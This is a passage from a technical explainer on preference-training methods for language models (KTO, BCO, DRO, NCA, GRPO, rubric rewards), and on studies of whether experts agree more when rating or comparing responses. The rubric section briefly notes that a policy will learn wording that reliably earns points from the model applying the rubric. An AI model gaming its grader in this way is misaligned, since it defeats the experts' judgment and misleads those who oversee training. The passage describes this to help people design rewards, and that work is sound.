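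Other teams have found smaller differences, or that DPO did better. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that KTO improved models only about half as much as DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on UltraFeedback in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. DPO led by 7.34 to 7.12 on MT-Bench, but KTO led by 91.9% to 90.6% on AlpacaEval, another test with an AI judge. KTO's large lead on mathematics may be specific to one model and dataset.

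Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when responses are already labeled good or bad, especially if one label is much more common. For pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the preferences are consistent and contain few errors, and KTO to do better if they are noisy or contradictory. This is partly because of how DPO handles disagreement. Suppose 60% of pharmacists prefer A to B, 40% prefer B, and β is 0.1. By their formula, DPO's best policy still produces B more often if the reference policy gave B more than 58 times A's probability, which is quite possible for long responses. A KTO update with equal weights on good and bad labels raises A's probability relative to B's.

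### A midpoint between good and bad

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the method of Jung and colleagues, treats the policy as a classifier that predicts whether an expert would pass a response. Writing r for β times the log ratio, as before, the loss is

good response: −log sigmoid( r − δ )

bad response: −log sigmoid( δ − r )

The shift δ is halfway between the average r of the good responses and the average r of the bad ones, and the trainer updates these averages during training.

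Jung and colleagues prove that the classifier's total loss on a good and a bad response to the same prompt is always greater than DPO's loss on the pair. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. Without δ, that bound can be very high. For example, if the good response has r = 3.2 and the bad one has r = 2.9, DPO's loss depends only on the margin of 0.3 and is 0.55. Without δ, the classifier's total loss is 2.99, nearly all of it from the bad response, because 2.9 is far above zero. Setting δ to the midpoint, 3.05, reduces the total to 1.24. In practice, the same δ is used for all prompts, so it fits some better than others.

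In tests with two models and two preference datasets, the classifier with the shift beat DPO in two of the four combinations. Without the shift, it did worse than DPO on Anthropic's dialogues.

The proof assumes that the good and bad responses answer the same prompts. If a model writes well but programs badly, most of its good labels will come from writing prompts and most of its bad ones from programming prompts. To correct for this, BCO trains a small additional classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone, then multiplies the loss on each bad response by the predicted chance of a good label divided by that of a bad one. A bad response to a prompt with an 80% chance of a good label gets a weight of 4, while a 20% chance gives a weight of 0.25. This makes the bad responses resemble the good ones in subject, but it also gives the least weight to bad responses in the subjects where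 the model fails most often. A team that hired experts to improve the model in those subjects might do better to collect more good responses there, from a stronger model or from the experts.

### A learned value for each prompt

KTO and BCO use one baseline for many prompts. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, developed at Google DeepMind, estimates the missing term for each prompt. A second network reads the prompt and outputs a value V(x), and both networks train on

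loss = ½ · ( reward − V(x) − β · log ratio )²

The reward can be a rating, or 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the ibuprofen example, β is 1 and the correct V(x) is log Z(x), or 0.55. Response A has a reward of 2 and, under the best policy, a log ratio of 1.45, so its loss is zero. The losses of B, C and D are also zero. If V(x) were wrongly 0, the loss would push up the probabilities of all four responses, including the dangerous D.

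V(x) can be estimated from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, but with only one response, the value network has to generalise from other prompts. It could also memorise each reward as V(x), which would bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. Richemond and colleagues prove that the best policy is the only solution, but their proof assumes data covering all the responses the reference policy might generate, so it doesn't rule out memorisation.

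In a comparison on UltraFeedback using T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters, an AI judge preferred DRO's answers to KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger. DRO had one advantage, because it used the full ratings while KTO received only whether each rating was above or below the batch average. In a separate test that examined the baseline more directly, with shorter training, DRO's answers beat the starting model's 76.6% of the time, but only 72.1% when a single baseline value was used for the whole batch.

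UltraFeedback has several rated responses for each prompt, so these results don't show how well DRO works when every prompt has just one. Richemond and colleagues also say they tested few tasks and only small models.

### Ratings that still need company

Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from a guessing game about a single response. Someone draws the response either from the reference policy or from the ideal policy, and the model must say which. A highly rated response more probably came from the ideal policy, but the exact probability again depends on Z(x). NCA estimates Z(x) from the ratings of K responses to the same prompt. Each response gets a share of the total,

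share = exp( rating / α ) / sum of exp( rating / α ) over the K responses

and the loss adds up, over the K responses,

−share · log sigmoid( r ) − (1/K) · log sigmoid( −r )

The first term raises a response's probability and the second lowers it, so at the start of training the probability rises if the response's share is above 1/K, which is 25% for four responses. With α at 1, the pharmacist's ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 give shares of 70%, 26%, 3% and 1%. The probability of A rises, that of B rises very slightly, and those of C and D fall. With α at 0.5, B's share is 12%, so its probability falls too, even though B passed.

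If a prompt has only one response, that response's share is 100% whatever its rating, and 1/K is also 1. The two terms then balance at r = 0, where training starts, so the model learns nothing. An expert can rate responses for NCA one at a time, but she must rate at least two for each prompt.

DPO trains only the difference between two responses' log ratios, which can grow even while the preferred response becomes less likely. NCA also sets a target for each response's own log ratio, and Chen and colleagues found that this kept the preferred response's probability from falling. With four rated responses per prompt, an AI judge preferred NCA's answers to DPO's 59.4% of the time. NCA scored slightly higher than DPO on MT-Bench and slightly lower on AlpacaEval.

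### Fine-tuning on the passed responses

The simplest use of pass-or-fail verdicts is to train the model to imitate the responses that passed. This takes only ordinary fine-tuning software, with no reference policy or baseline. But if the experts pass a third of the responses, the other two-thirds of their verdicts only remove material from the training set, and nothing trains the model against the mistake of telling the person the combination is safe. Training also gives the bare answer B the same weight as the fuller answer A.

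In the APO experiments, imitating the winning responses beat the other methods only where GPT-4-turbo had written new answers. So imitation seems best suited to responses that are clearly better than the model's own, such as answers that experts write themselves.

Conditional fine-tuning makes some use of responses judged bad. Each response carries a marker for good or bad during training, and the finished model is always prompted with the marker for good. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared this method with DPO, DPO did at least as well at every model size and significantly better from 13 billion parameters upwards.

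### Reward models trained on single labels

All these methods change the policy directly. A team can instead use single labels to train a reward model. For ratings, the usual method is regression, which minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the expert's rating. For passes and failures it is classification, with the loss

passed response: −log sigmoid( score )

failed response: −log sigmoid( −score )

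A score of 0 then means a predicted 50% chance of passing, whatever the prompt, whereas a Bradley-Terry model has no such fixed level. But a classifier also learns which questions are hard. If most answers about drug interactions fail, it can reduce its loss by giving all of them low scores, which doesn't help choose the best answer to one question.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested how giving up the pairs affects a reward model. They argue that a reward model used to select responses only has to put them in the right order. They split each comparison into a winner labelled 1 and a loser labelled 0, and trained a classifier that treated the two as unrelated. The labels came from an existing reward model instead of a human judge, which let them control how often the labels were wrong. They then used each new reward model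 to choose the best of 500 responses and scored the choice with the existing model.

The classifiers did better overall than Bradley-Terry models across six language models and two datasets. With 40,000 labelled pairs, Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased towards 38%. Human judges may well make enough errors for classifiers to do better. The researchers who compared Reddit summaries agreed 73% of the time, which would mean each was wrong about 16% of the time if their errors were independent.

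The result supports stand-alone verdicts less strongly than it appears to. Every prompt had one good and one bad label, so the classifier could not reduce its loss by learning which prompts were hard. Real verdicts are rarely so balanced, since an expert may fail every response to a difficult question. A good label also meant only that the response had won a comparison. Sun and colleagues did not test regression on ratings.

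Experts can also judge parts of a response. Hugging Face defines a record format that lists a response's steps and gives each step a true-or-false label. A reward model trained on such records can identify the step at which a calculation went wrong.

### Comparing scores within a group

Once a reward model or a program can score responses, reinforcement learning can make its own comparisons. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this for every prompt. The policy writes several responses, the scorer gives each a number, and the trainer computes

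advantage = ( score − average score of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's scores

It then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As in RLOO, it compares responses by subtracting an average, so no person has to judge a pair.

If A and B pass and C and D fail, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only A passes, A gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A strict pass-or-fail standard can therefore waste many prompts on which the model always fails, whereas a finer score would still separate a poor answer from a dangerous one.

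The training file for GRPO contains only prompts, because the model generates the responses during training. It generates far too many for experts to read, so their judgment has to be built into the scorer. For mathematics, the scorer can be a program that checks the final answer. For a question about ibuprofen, it can be a rubric or a reward model trained on expert labels.

### Rubrics as rewards

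A rubric is a list of criteria for the answer to a particular prompt, each worth some points. An expert writes the criteria, and a language model checks each new response against them. Developers began using rubrics as rewards in 2025 and 2026, for medicine and other subjects where a program cannot check the answer.

The pharmacist might give 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and work against the drug, 3 for telling the person to consult a pharmacist or doctor, 1 for asking which drug the person takes and 1 for suggesting another painkiller to discuss. She might subtract 8 for saying that the combination is safe. A then earns 10 points, B 8, C 3 and D −8. Under GRPO, the advantages are about +0.97, +0.68, −0.04 and −1.61. C failed her standard, but its advantage is close to zero because D scored so much lower. If a failing response should never benefit from worse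 responses in its group, the team could score any response that lacks the warning as zero, or train only on groups in which at least one response passes.

Checking a response against each criterion is a single-response assessment against a written standard, but the pharmacist does most of her work before any response exists. One rubric can score thousands of responses, whereas a verdict on A applies only to A. But the reward covers only what she thought to write down, so an answer that meets every criterion and also recommends a dangerous dose would get full marks. The language model that applies the rubric can also make mistakes, and the policy will learn any wording that reliably earns points from it. Experts should therefore judge a sample of the scored responses, one at a time, during training.

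### Which labels each method accepts

The last column of the table shows what the corresponding trainer in TRL takes, according to Hugging Face. A dash means that TRL lists no trainer under that name, though another trainer may offer the loss as an option. For example, the KTO trainer offers APO-zero for unpaired labels as an alternative loss that doesn't need z0. TRL's reward-model trainer accepts only pairs, so a team that wants a classifier or a regression model has to use other software. Oumi, another open-source library, stores KTO data in the same form as TRL.

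| Method | Judgments it can use | What it measures a response against | Record for TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ORPO | Paired comparisons | The other response | Pair |
| IPO, SimPO, APO-down | Paired comparisons | The other response | – |
| Joint preference optimization | Comparisons within or between prompts | The other prompt and response | – |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | Paired comparisons | The other response | Pair |
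| Nash learning | Paired comparisons, through a preference model | An opponent's response | Prompt only |
| APO-zero | Paired comparisons or unpaired labels | The reference policy | Unpaired label or pair, in the KTO trainer |
| KTO | Unpaired labels | A batch estimate of the policy's average response | Unpaired label or pair |
| BCO | Unpaired labels | The midpoint between average good and bad responses | Unpaired label or pair |
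| DRO | Ratings or unpaired labels | A learned value for the prompt | – |
| NCA | Ratings of two or more responses per prompt, or paired comparisons | The other responses' ratings | – |
| Fine-tuning on passes | Passed responses only | Nothing | Prompt and completion |
| Classification reward model | Unpaired labels | A fixed zero | – |
| Regression reward model | Ratings | The rating scale | – |
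| GRPO, RLOO | Any judgments that can train or define a scorer, including rubrics | Other responses in the group | Prompt only |

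## How reliable and how fast each kind of judgment is

The early teams preferred comparisons partly because they found people more consistent at comparing than at scoring. In later experiments that tested this directly, comparing was far more accurate for some material and no better for other material.

### Crowdworkers on quick tasks

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven short tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. A hundred people did each task, for 20 cents each. Some, chosen at random, gave a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the item in each pair with the larger number.

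To compare the two groups, the team converted the scores into choices. A worker who estimated one distance at 500 miles and the next at 800 was counted as choosing the second, and a tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct score, so for those two tasks the team measured error by how often workers disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
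|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

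Guessing would give an error of 50%, so workers who estimated distances ordered them almost at random, while those who compared distances were usually right. The format made hardly any difference for taglines. Comparing had the lower error on all seven tasks, which suggests that people don't compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads. If they did, both groups would have made about the same number of mistakes.

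Comparing was also faster, but the times are for a whole task rather than a single judgment. Judging ten photographs takes ten age estimates but perhaps only five comparisons. If so, each comparison took about 6 seconds and each estimate about 7, and most of the time saved came from giving fewer answers.

The workers were not experts, and they could take in most of the items at a glance. Finding spelling mistakes required the most careful reading, and on that task both groups did little better than guessing.

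### Why the theory gives no threshold

A lower error per judgment doesn't settle which format is better, because a score carries more information than a choice between two items. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each format can recover the items' true qualities. They assumed that a score is the item's quality plus random noise, and that in a comparison the first item wins if its quality, minus the other's, plus random noise, is above zero. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, the best method's average squared error per item, in the worst case, is

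scores: (d / n) · σ_score²

comparisons: between 0.0008 · k · (d / n) · σ_comp² and (5 / k²) · (d / n) · σ_comp²

Here σ_score and σ_comp are the typical sizes of the noise in the two formats. k equals Φ(2B/σ_comp) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_comp)), where B is the largest quality an item can have, measured from the average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. k is never more than 0.25, and it shrinks as the differences in quality grow relative to the noise. When one item is so much better that everybody picks it, the choices no longer show how much better it is.

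The factor d / n appears in both lines, so the better format depends on the noise, not on the number of items or judgments. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) extended this result in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* to a wider class of models that includes Bradley-Terry, but they did not specify the constants in their bounds.

The bounds are much too wide to show how much noisier scoring must be before a team should choose comparison. Even with k at 0.25, where the bounds are closest together, the upper one is 400,000 times the lower. Comparison is certain to be better only if its noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scoring, and certain to be worse only if its noise is more than 70 times as large. Nearly every real task falls between these limits. The 2014 paper recommends measuring the noise of both formats in a small pilot and then consulting the bounds. The pilot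 is good advice, but the bounds will rarely settle the choice. The theorem also assumes that comparisons link all the items, whereas experts normally compare only responses to the same prompt.

In their experiments, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their answers. For distances, the squared error was 0.17 from comparisons and 0.33 from scores. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from scores, a gap far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately on all three tasks in this test. However, the team rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the errors, which gave the comparison estimates a scale that comparisons alone can't provide.

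### Measuring agreement

An expert's score for a new answer about ibuprofen can't be checked against a known correct score. Researchers therefore usually measure *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which different assessors give the same item the same label.

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two assessors agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Suppose two pharmacists judge 100 responses, each passes 90, and they agree on 90. If they had handed out their passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. *Cohen's kappa* removes the part due to chance:

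kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each pharmacist had passed only 50 responses, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. *Randolph's kappa* assumes that chance would use every label equally often, so it is 0.80 in both cases. *Fleiss' kappa* works for more than two assessors and, like Cohen's, accounts for how often they use each label. One study's kappa can therefore look better than another's simply because the researchers chose a different version.

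For ratings, a *weighted kappa* treats near misses as partial agreement. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-point difference between ratings counts four times as much as a one-point difference. For whole rankings, *Kendall's W* is 1 when all the assessors produce the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated.

### Students judging chatbot answers

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested both formats on language-model responses. They took 720 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, each with two responses. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science rated the responses singly from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same students saw the responses in pairs, chose the better one or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. Two students judged each item. All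 the students had an hour of training, but the instructions left "quality" undefined to allow for personal interpretations.

Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons when strength of preference was included. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, so Dsouza and Kovatchev also reduced both sets to plain preferences, counting the higher-rated response as the preferred one. Kappa was then 0.38 for preferences derived from ratings and 0.40 for direct comparisons. Two students gave exactly the same verdict 54% of the time through ratings and 59% through comparisons. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, agreement was 86% through ratings and 81% through comparisons. None of these differences is large or consistent enough to justify preferring one format.

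When two students disagreed strongly about a pair in one format, they usually did not in the other, and the sizes of their disagreements correlated at only 0.2 across formats. Much of what looks like ambiguity in a response may therefore come from the question asked about it or from an assessor's momentary judgment.

### Art experts judging paintings

A study of Chinese painting with expert assessors did find an advantage for comparisons. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 specialists from fine-arts academies and divided them into panels of five, one each for flower-and-bird, landscape and figure painting. Each panel judged 50 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The experts first rated each painting from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to show what each score meant. After two days'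 rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, with ties allowed.

Agreement among the experts (Kendall's W) averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The difference was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour. Agreement was lower for ratings partly because the experts used the rating scale differently, which doesn't affect comparisons. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

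But the experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings. Each expert's ranking of the 50 paintings came from either 612 comparisons, about 24 per painting, or a single rating of each painting. Occasional slips average out over many comparisons but not in a single rating, so the comparisons would produce a higher Kendall's W even if each one were no more reliable than a rating.

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe controls meant to equalise the number of judgments and experts. For the first, they converted each expert's ratings into outcomes for the same 612 pairs that the experts had compared directly. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the outcomes derived from ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when comparing directly and on 29% when outcomes were derived from ratings. This is the study's best evidence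 that comparing helps, because each direct outcome comes from a single comparison, so averaging can't explain the higher agreement. However, the control doesn't equalise the experts' work, since each expert's 612 derived outcomes came from only 50 ratings. A five-point scale also forces many ties, which probably account for some of the lower agreement.

The second control varied the size of the panel. The order from one expert's comparisons correlated with the full panel's order at 0.860 on average, compared with 0.791 for the order from one expert's ratings. With three experts, the average correlations were 0.947 for comparisons and 0.910 for ratings. Each expert still made over twelve times as many comparisons as ratings.

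Neither control equalises the time experts spent. The ratings took about 7 hours in total and the comparisons about 108, or roughly half an hour of rating and seven hours of comparing per expert. Three experts' ratings, which together took about an hour and a half, came closer to their panel's final order than one expert's seven hours of comparisons (0.910 against 0.860). This test somewhat favours the ratings, because three experts make up more of the five-person panel than one does. Still, the study doesn't show that comparisons produce a more reliable order for the same amount of expert time.

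The experts rated every painting before comparing any, which may also have helped the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity could have had an effect.

### From paintings to long answers

Judging a painting resembles judging an answer's style, because both require trained taste and involve criteria that experts weigh differently. The advantage of comparisons may well carry over to questions of tone or clarity. It is less likely to carry over to correctness, because a painting contains no factual claims to check, such as a drug dosage.

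Paintings also take less time to examine than long answers. The experts' median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for rating a painting on all five criteria and from 21 to 28 seconds for comparing a pair, so seeing a second painting added little time. To compare two long answers, an expert has to read both and remember the first while reading the second, which takes longer and gives her more chances to overlook something.

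In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), physicians took four minutes on average to judge a clinical answer on three criteria, although the answers averaged only about 130 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. The study didn't include comparisons, but a physician comparing two such answers with the same care would almost certainly need at least enough time to read and check both.

Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study of machine translation by Song and colleagues, in which assessors agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one. Marking errors is a different task from giving a rating, so the study doesn't show that assessors agree more when comparing than when rating.

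### What changes agreement among experts

How much experts agree when judging single responses depends heavily on what they are asked. Bologna and colleagues hired six physicians to assess 300 answers that other physicians, GPT-4 or a Llama model had written to real patients' questions. Three physicians judged each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicates risks. Sometimes they judged the whole answer, and sometimes up to six of its sentences individually.

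| Criterion | Randolph's kappa, whole answer | Randolph's kappa, single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of counting the sentence judgments, either separately or combined into one verdict on the answer.

A physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, so judging by sentence suits correctness. Relevance depends on how the sentences together address the question. To judge whether an answer communicates risks, a physician must notice what is missing, and the physicians agreed poorly on risk communication whichever unit they judged. The pharmacist's standard for ibuprofen also requires her to notice a missing warning, but it names the warning, so she can look for it without thinking of every risk the answer might have mentioned. Bologna and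 colleagues suggest that later studies test checklists of risks.

The high agreement figures for correctness may overstate how reliable those judgments are. Nearly all the answers scored well, and Randolph's kappa, unlike Cohen's, doesn't subtract the agreement that comes from giving almost everything the same label.

Experts can also agree well on one aspect of a response and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained assessors judged 60 responses to people in distress. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 on whether a response soothes the person, 0.69 on whether it offers another view of the situation, and 0.40 on whether it endorses the person's account of events or of who is to blame. With so few responses, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

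Agreement also depends on the scale. Bologna and colleagues collected judgments on five points, from "disagree" to "agree", but merged them into three before calculating agreement. They found that separating "agree" from "partially agree" added variation but nothing useful. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students gave a response the same rating 36% of the time, and ratings within one point of each other 72% of the time. A coarser scale makes agreement easier but hides any real difference between a good response and an excellent one.

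On longer scales, how reliable the judgments look can depend heavily on the measure of agreement. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked three legal experts to mark 50 answers to law-exam questions from 0 to 10. The marks had an average correlation of 0.70, which looks good, but weighted kappa was 0.49, and two experts' marks for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average. Correlation ignores consistent differences in strictness. If one expert always gave two points less than another, their marks would correlate perfectly even though they never matched. That does little harm if a team only wants to rank the answers. But with a pass mark of 6, an answer that gets 5 from one expert and 7 from the other would pass or fail depending on which expert marked it.

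### Why the studies disagree

Two assessors can disagree because they use the scale differently or because they value different things. Paired comparison removes only the first kind of disagreement. This would explain much of the pattern in these results.

Comparing may help most when people agree on what they are judging but not on how to score it. Most people have only a vague sense of a distance in miles, but they agree on what makes one distance longer than another, so comparing cut their errors from 46% to 17%. It helped much less with ages, because people know from daily life what a 40-year-old looks like. It hardly helped with taglines, because what makes a good one is a matter of taste. The art experts shared written criteria but used the scale very differently, so comparing could help them. The students had no shared definition of quality. If one valued caution and another helpfulness,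 seeing two responses side by side would not bring them closer. This explanation fits all the studies, but none was designed to test it.

Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people compared how well captions fitted their images, and any two of them agreed 95% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to the many comparisons between captions of very different quality. Almost anyone can see that response A about ibuprofen is better than D. It is much harder to choose between two careful answers from the same model, and training data may contain many such pairs.

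This fits the earlier expectation that comparing answers will help the pharmacist more with clarity than with safety or correctness. That expectation is still a prediction, because none of these studies had experts judge long language-model answers in both formats.

### Agreement and correctness

Assessors can agree and still be wrong. In the clinical study, answers written by physicians scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when assessors judged whole answers, but 0.99 when they judged single sentences. The assessors agreed more on the sentences, but that does not mean that 0.99 is more accurate. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the whole-answer scores were too low, because the physicians wrote shorter answers than the models and assessors may mistake length for quality. But judging single sentences can miss omissions and errors that involve more than one sentence. For example, every sentence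 in response C about ibuprofen could be true, and the response would still fail because it leaves out the warning.

A team can also raise its agreement figures by removing the items its assessors disagree on most, though this doesn't improve any of the judgments. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items on which students disagreed most, weighted kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for comparisons. They suggest such filtering as a way to get cleaner training data. But it may discard the cases for which a team most needs an expert, those in which a response contains a subtle error that only one of the two assessors noticed.

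Chi and colleagues asked 94 members of the public to look for the same behaviours as the trained assessors, with about three people judging each response. A majority marked endorsement in only 18 of the 30 cases where both trained assessors had marked it. The same members of the public rated responses written in the style of a friend and of a therapist as about equally helpful, although other ratings in the study showed that the friend-style responses endorsed the person's account more often. Adding more such assessors would make the majority vote more stable but would not necessarily reveal the cases they tend to miss.

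Even the trained assessors are an imperfect reference, because they agreed poorly with each other on endorsement. Shah and colleagues could check judgments of the distances between cities more easily because they could look up the answers. A team that hires pharmacists can come close to this by planting errors in some responses, such as a wrong maximum dose, and counting how many each pharmacist catches.

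## What each kind of judgment leaves out

Ratings and comparisons can be equally reliable and still disagree about which of two responses is better. To see how often this happens, Bansal and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Thirteen workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the responses in each pair and could call a tie. They then combined three workers' judgments in each format and checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one workers preferred in the comparison.

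The formats gave different verdicts on 59% of the pairs. The table shows how often each combination occurred.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: response 1 better | Comparison: response 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In 14%, the formats produced opposite winners. That is about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner, compared with the half expected from coin flips. Not all of these reversals were close calls, since the two responses' ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 where the formats agreed on the winner.

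Different people answered the two questions, so the question asked may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues also checked one worker's comparisons against the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% (40.6 plus half of 45). People who answered different questions therefore agreed about as much as people who answered the same one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the table combines three workers on each side, which should remove some of the noise. Some of the 59% disagreement probably comes from the question, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

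The same uncertainty affects another of their tests, in which workers saw both responses together and rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the single ratings on 58% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues think that people attend to different qualities when they see two responses at once. If so, a form that asks for two ratings side by side does not collect single-response assessments, even though it records them in the same format.

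The workers' written explanations give one example of how attention can shift. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people and the word "peeling". Neither response contained a blank, and the second also broke the rules on length and on repeating names. Three raters gave the first response 4, 4 and 5, and three others gave the second 2, 1 and 2. But two of the three people who compared the responses chose the second, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". Since both responses had failed the task, these two people may have chosen the more entertaining one.

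### The question used for testing

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ratings or comparisons train a better reward model. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons for training. Each reward model then chose the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts, and crowdworkers judged its choices against responses from OpenAI's DaVinci-003.

When the crowdworkers compared responses, those chosen by the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for those chosen by the model trained on ratings and 33.9% for a randomly chosen Alpaca response. When the crowdworkers rated the responses singly, and the higher rating counted as a win, the model trained on comparisons no longer had an advantage. Its win rate was 4.3 points above that of the random choice, and the win rate of the model trained on ratings was 5 points above it.

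This pattern persisted when the team converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the loss doesn't explain it. The cause seems to lie in the labels themselves, although a model produced them. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150, so the six-point advantage of comparisons doesn't show that they are better value.

A team that trains a model on comparisons and tests it only with comparisons may overestimate its progress. To find out how many of the finished model's answers about drug interactions are safe to give, its pharmacists have to judge each answer on its own against a standard.

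### What a comparison leaves out

When the pharmacist prefers C to D, the record doesn't show that both failed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, measured how much this missing information can matter in training. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9, built pairs from the scores, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. They kept the mix of score gaps the same and varied only how good the preferred responses were, a difference nobody could have seen in the records without the scores. Pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 led to benchmark results 9.35 points higher, on average, than pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less.

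A comparison also omits how much better one response is than the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that without this information, a team cannot guarantee that it will get the best model, however many comparisons it collects. In their example, model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better spelling and style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each of B's improvements is worth 0.2, A is much better overall.

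Paired comparisons don't record how much a developer cares about each prompt. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and the first model is better on one prompt and the second model on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better in each case, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They prefer different models, yet their comparisons are identical. Any training method will select the same model from identical data, so one developer won't get the model they prefer.

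Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose one response over another does not reliably show how much better it is. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice. The Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the size of a difference from these frequencies, would treat the two improvements as equally large.

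The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of priorities, but it does not show that comparisons usually lead to the wrong model. It also matters only when a model has to get worse on some prompts to improve on others. This happens in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with.

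### Putting a price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask how much the labeler would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labelers made more than 25,000 such judgments. In one case, the worse response to a question about data structures was only the error text "#NAME?", and the labeler valued a proper answer at 6.34. In another, the better response only explained the term "nuclear family" more formally, and the labeler valued the improvement at 0.13. The labelers said naming a sum made each judgment take roughly 6 to 10% longer.

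To train on these sums, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO's loss to

loss = ( β · log ratio of preferred − β · log ratio of rejected − w )²

where w is the sum the labeler named, rescaled so that generous and frugal labelers count equally. This is much like IPO's loss, except that each pair has its own target.

In the first of three tests of the idea, labelers judged responses to three prompts and then said which they preferred overall of two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on the sums selected the preferred model 90% of the time, and DPO did so 83% of the time. This result is the most direct support for the argument, although it also shows that plain choices were usually enough.

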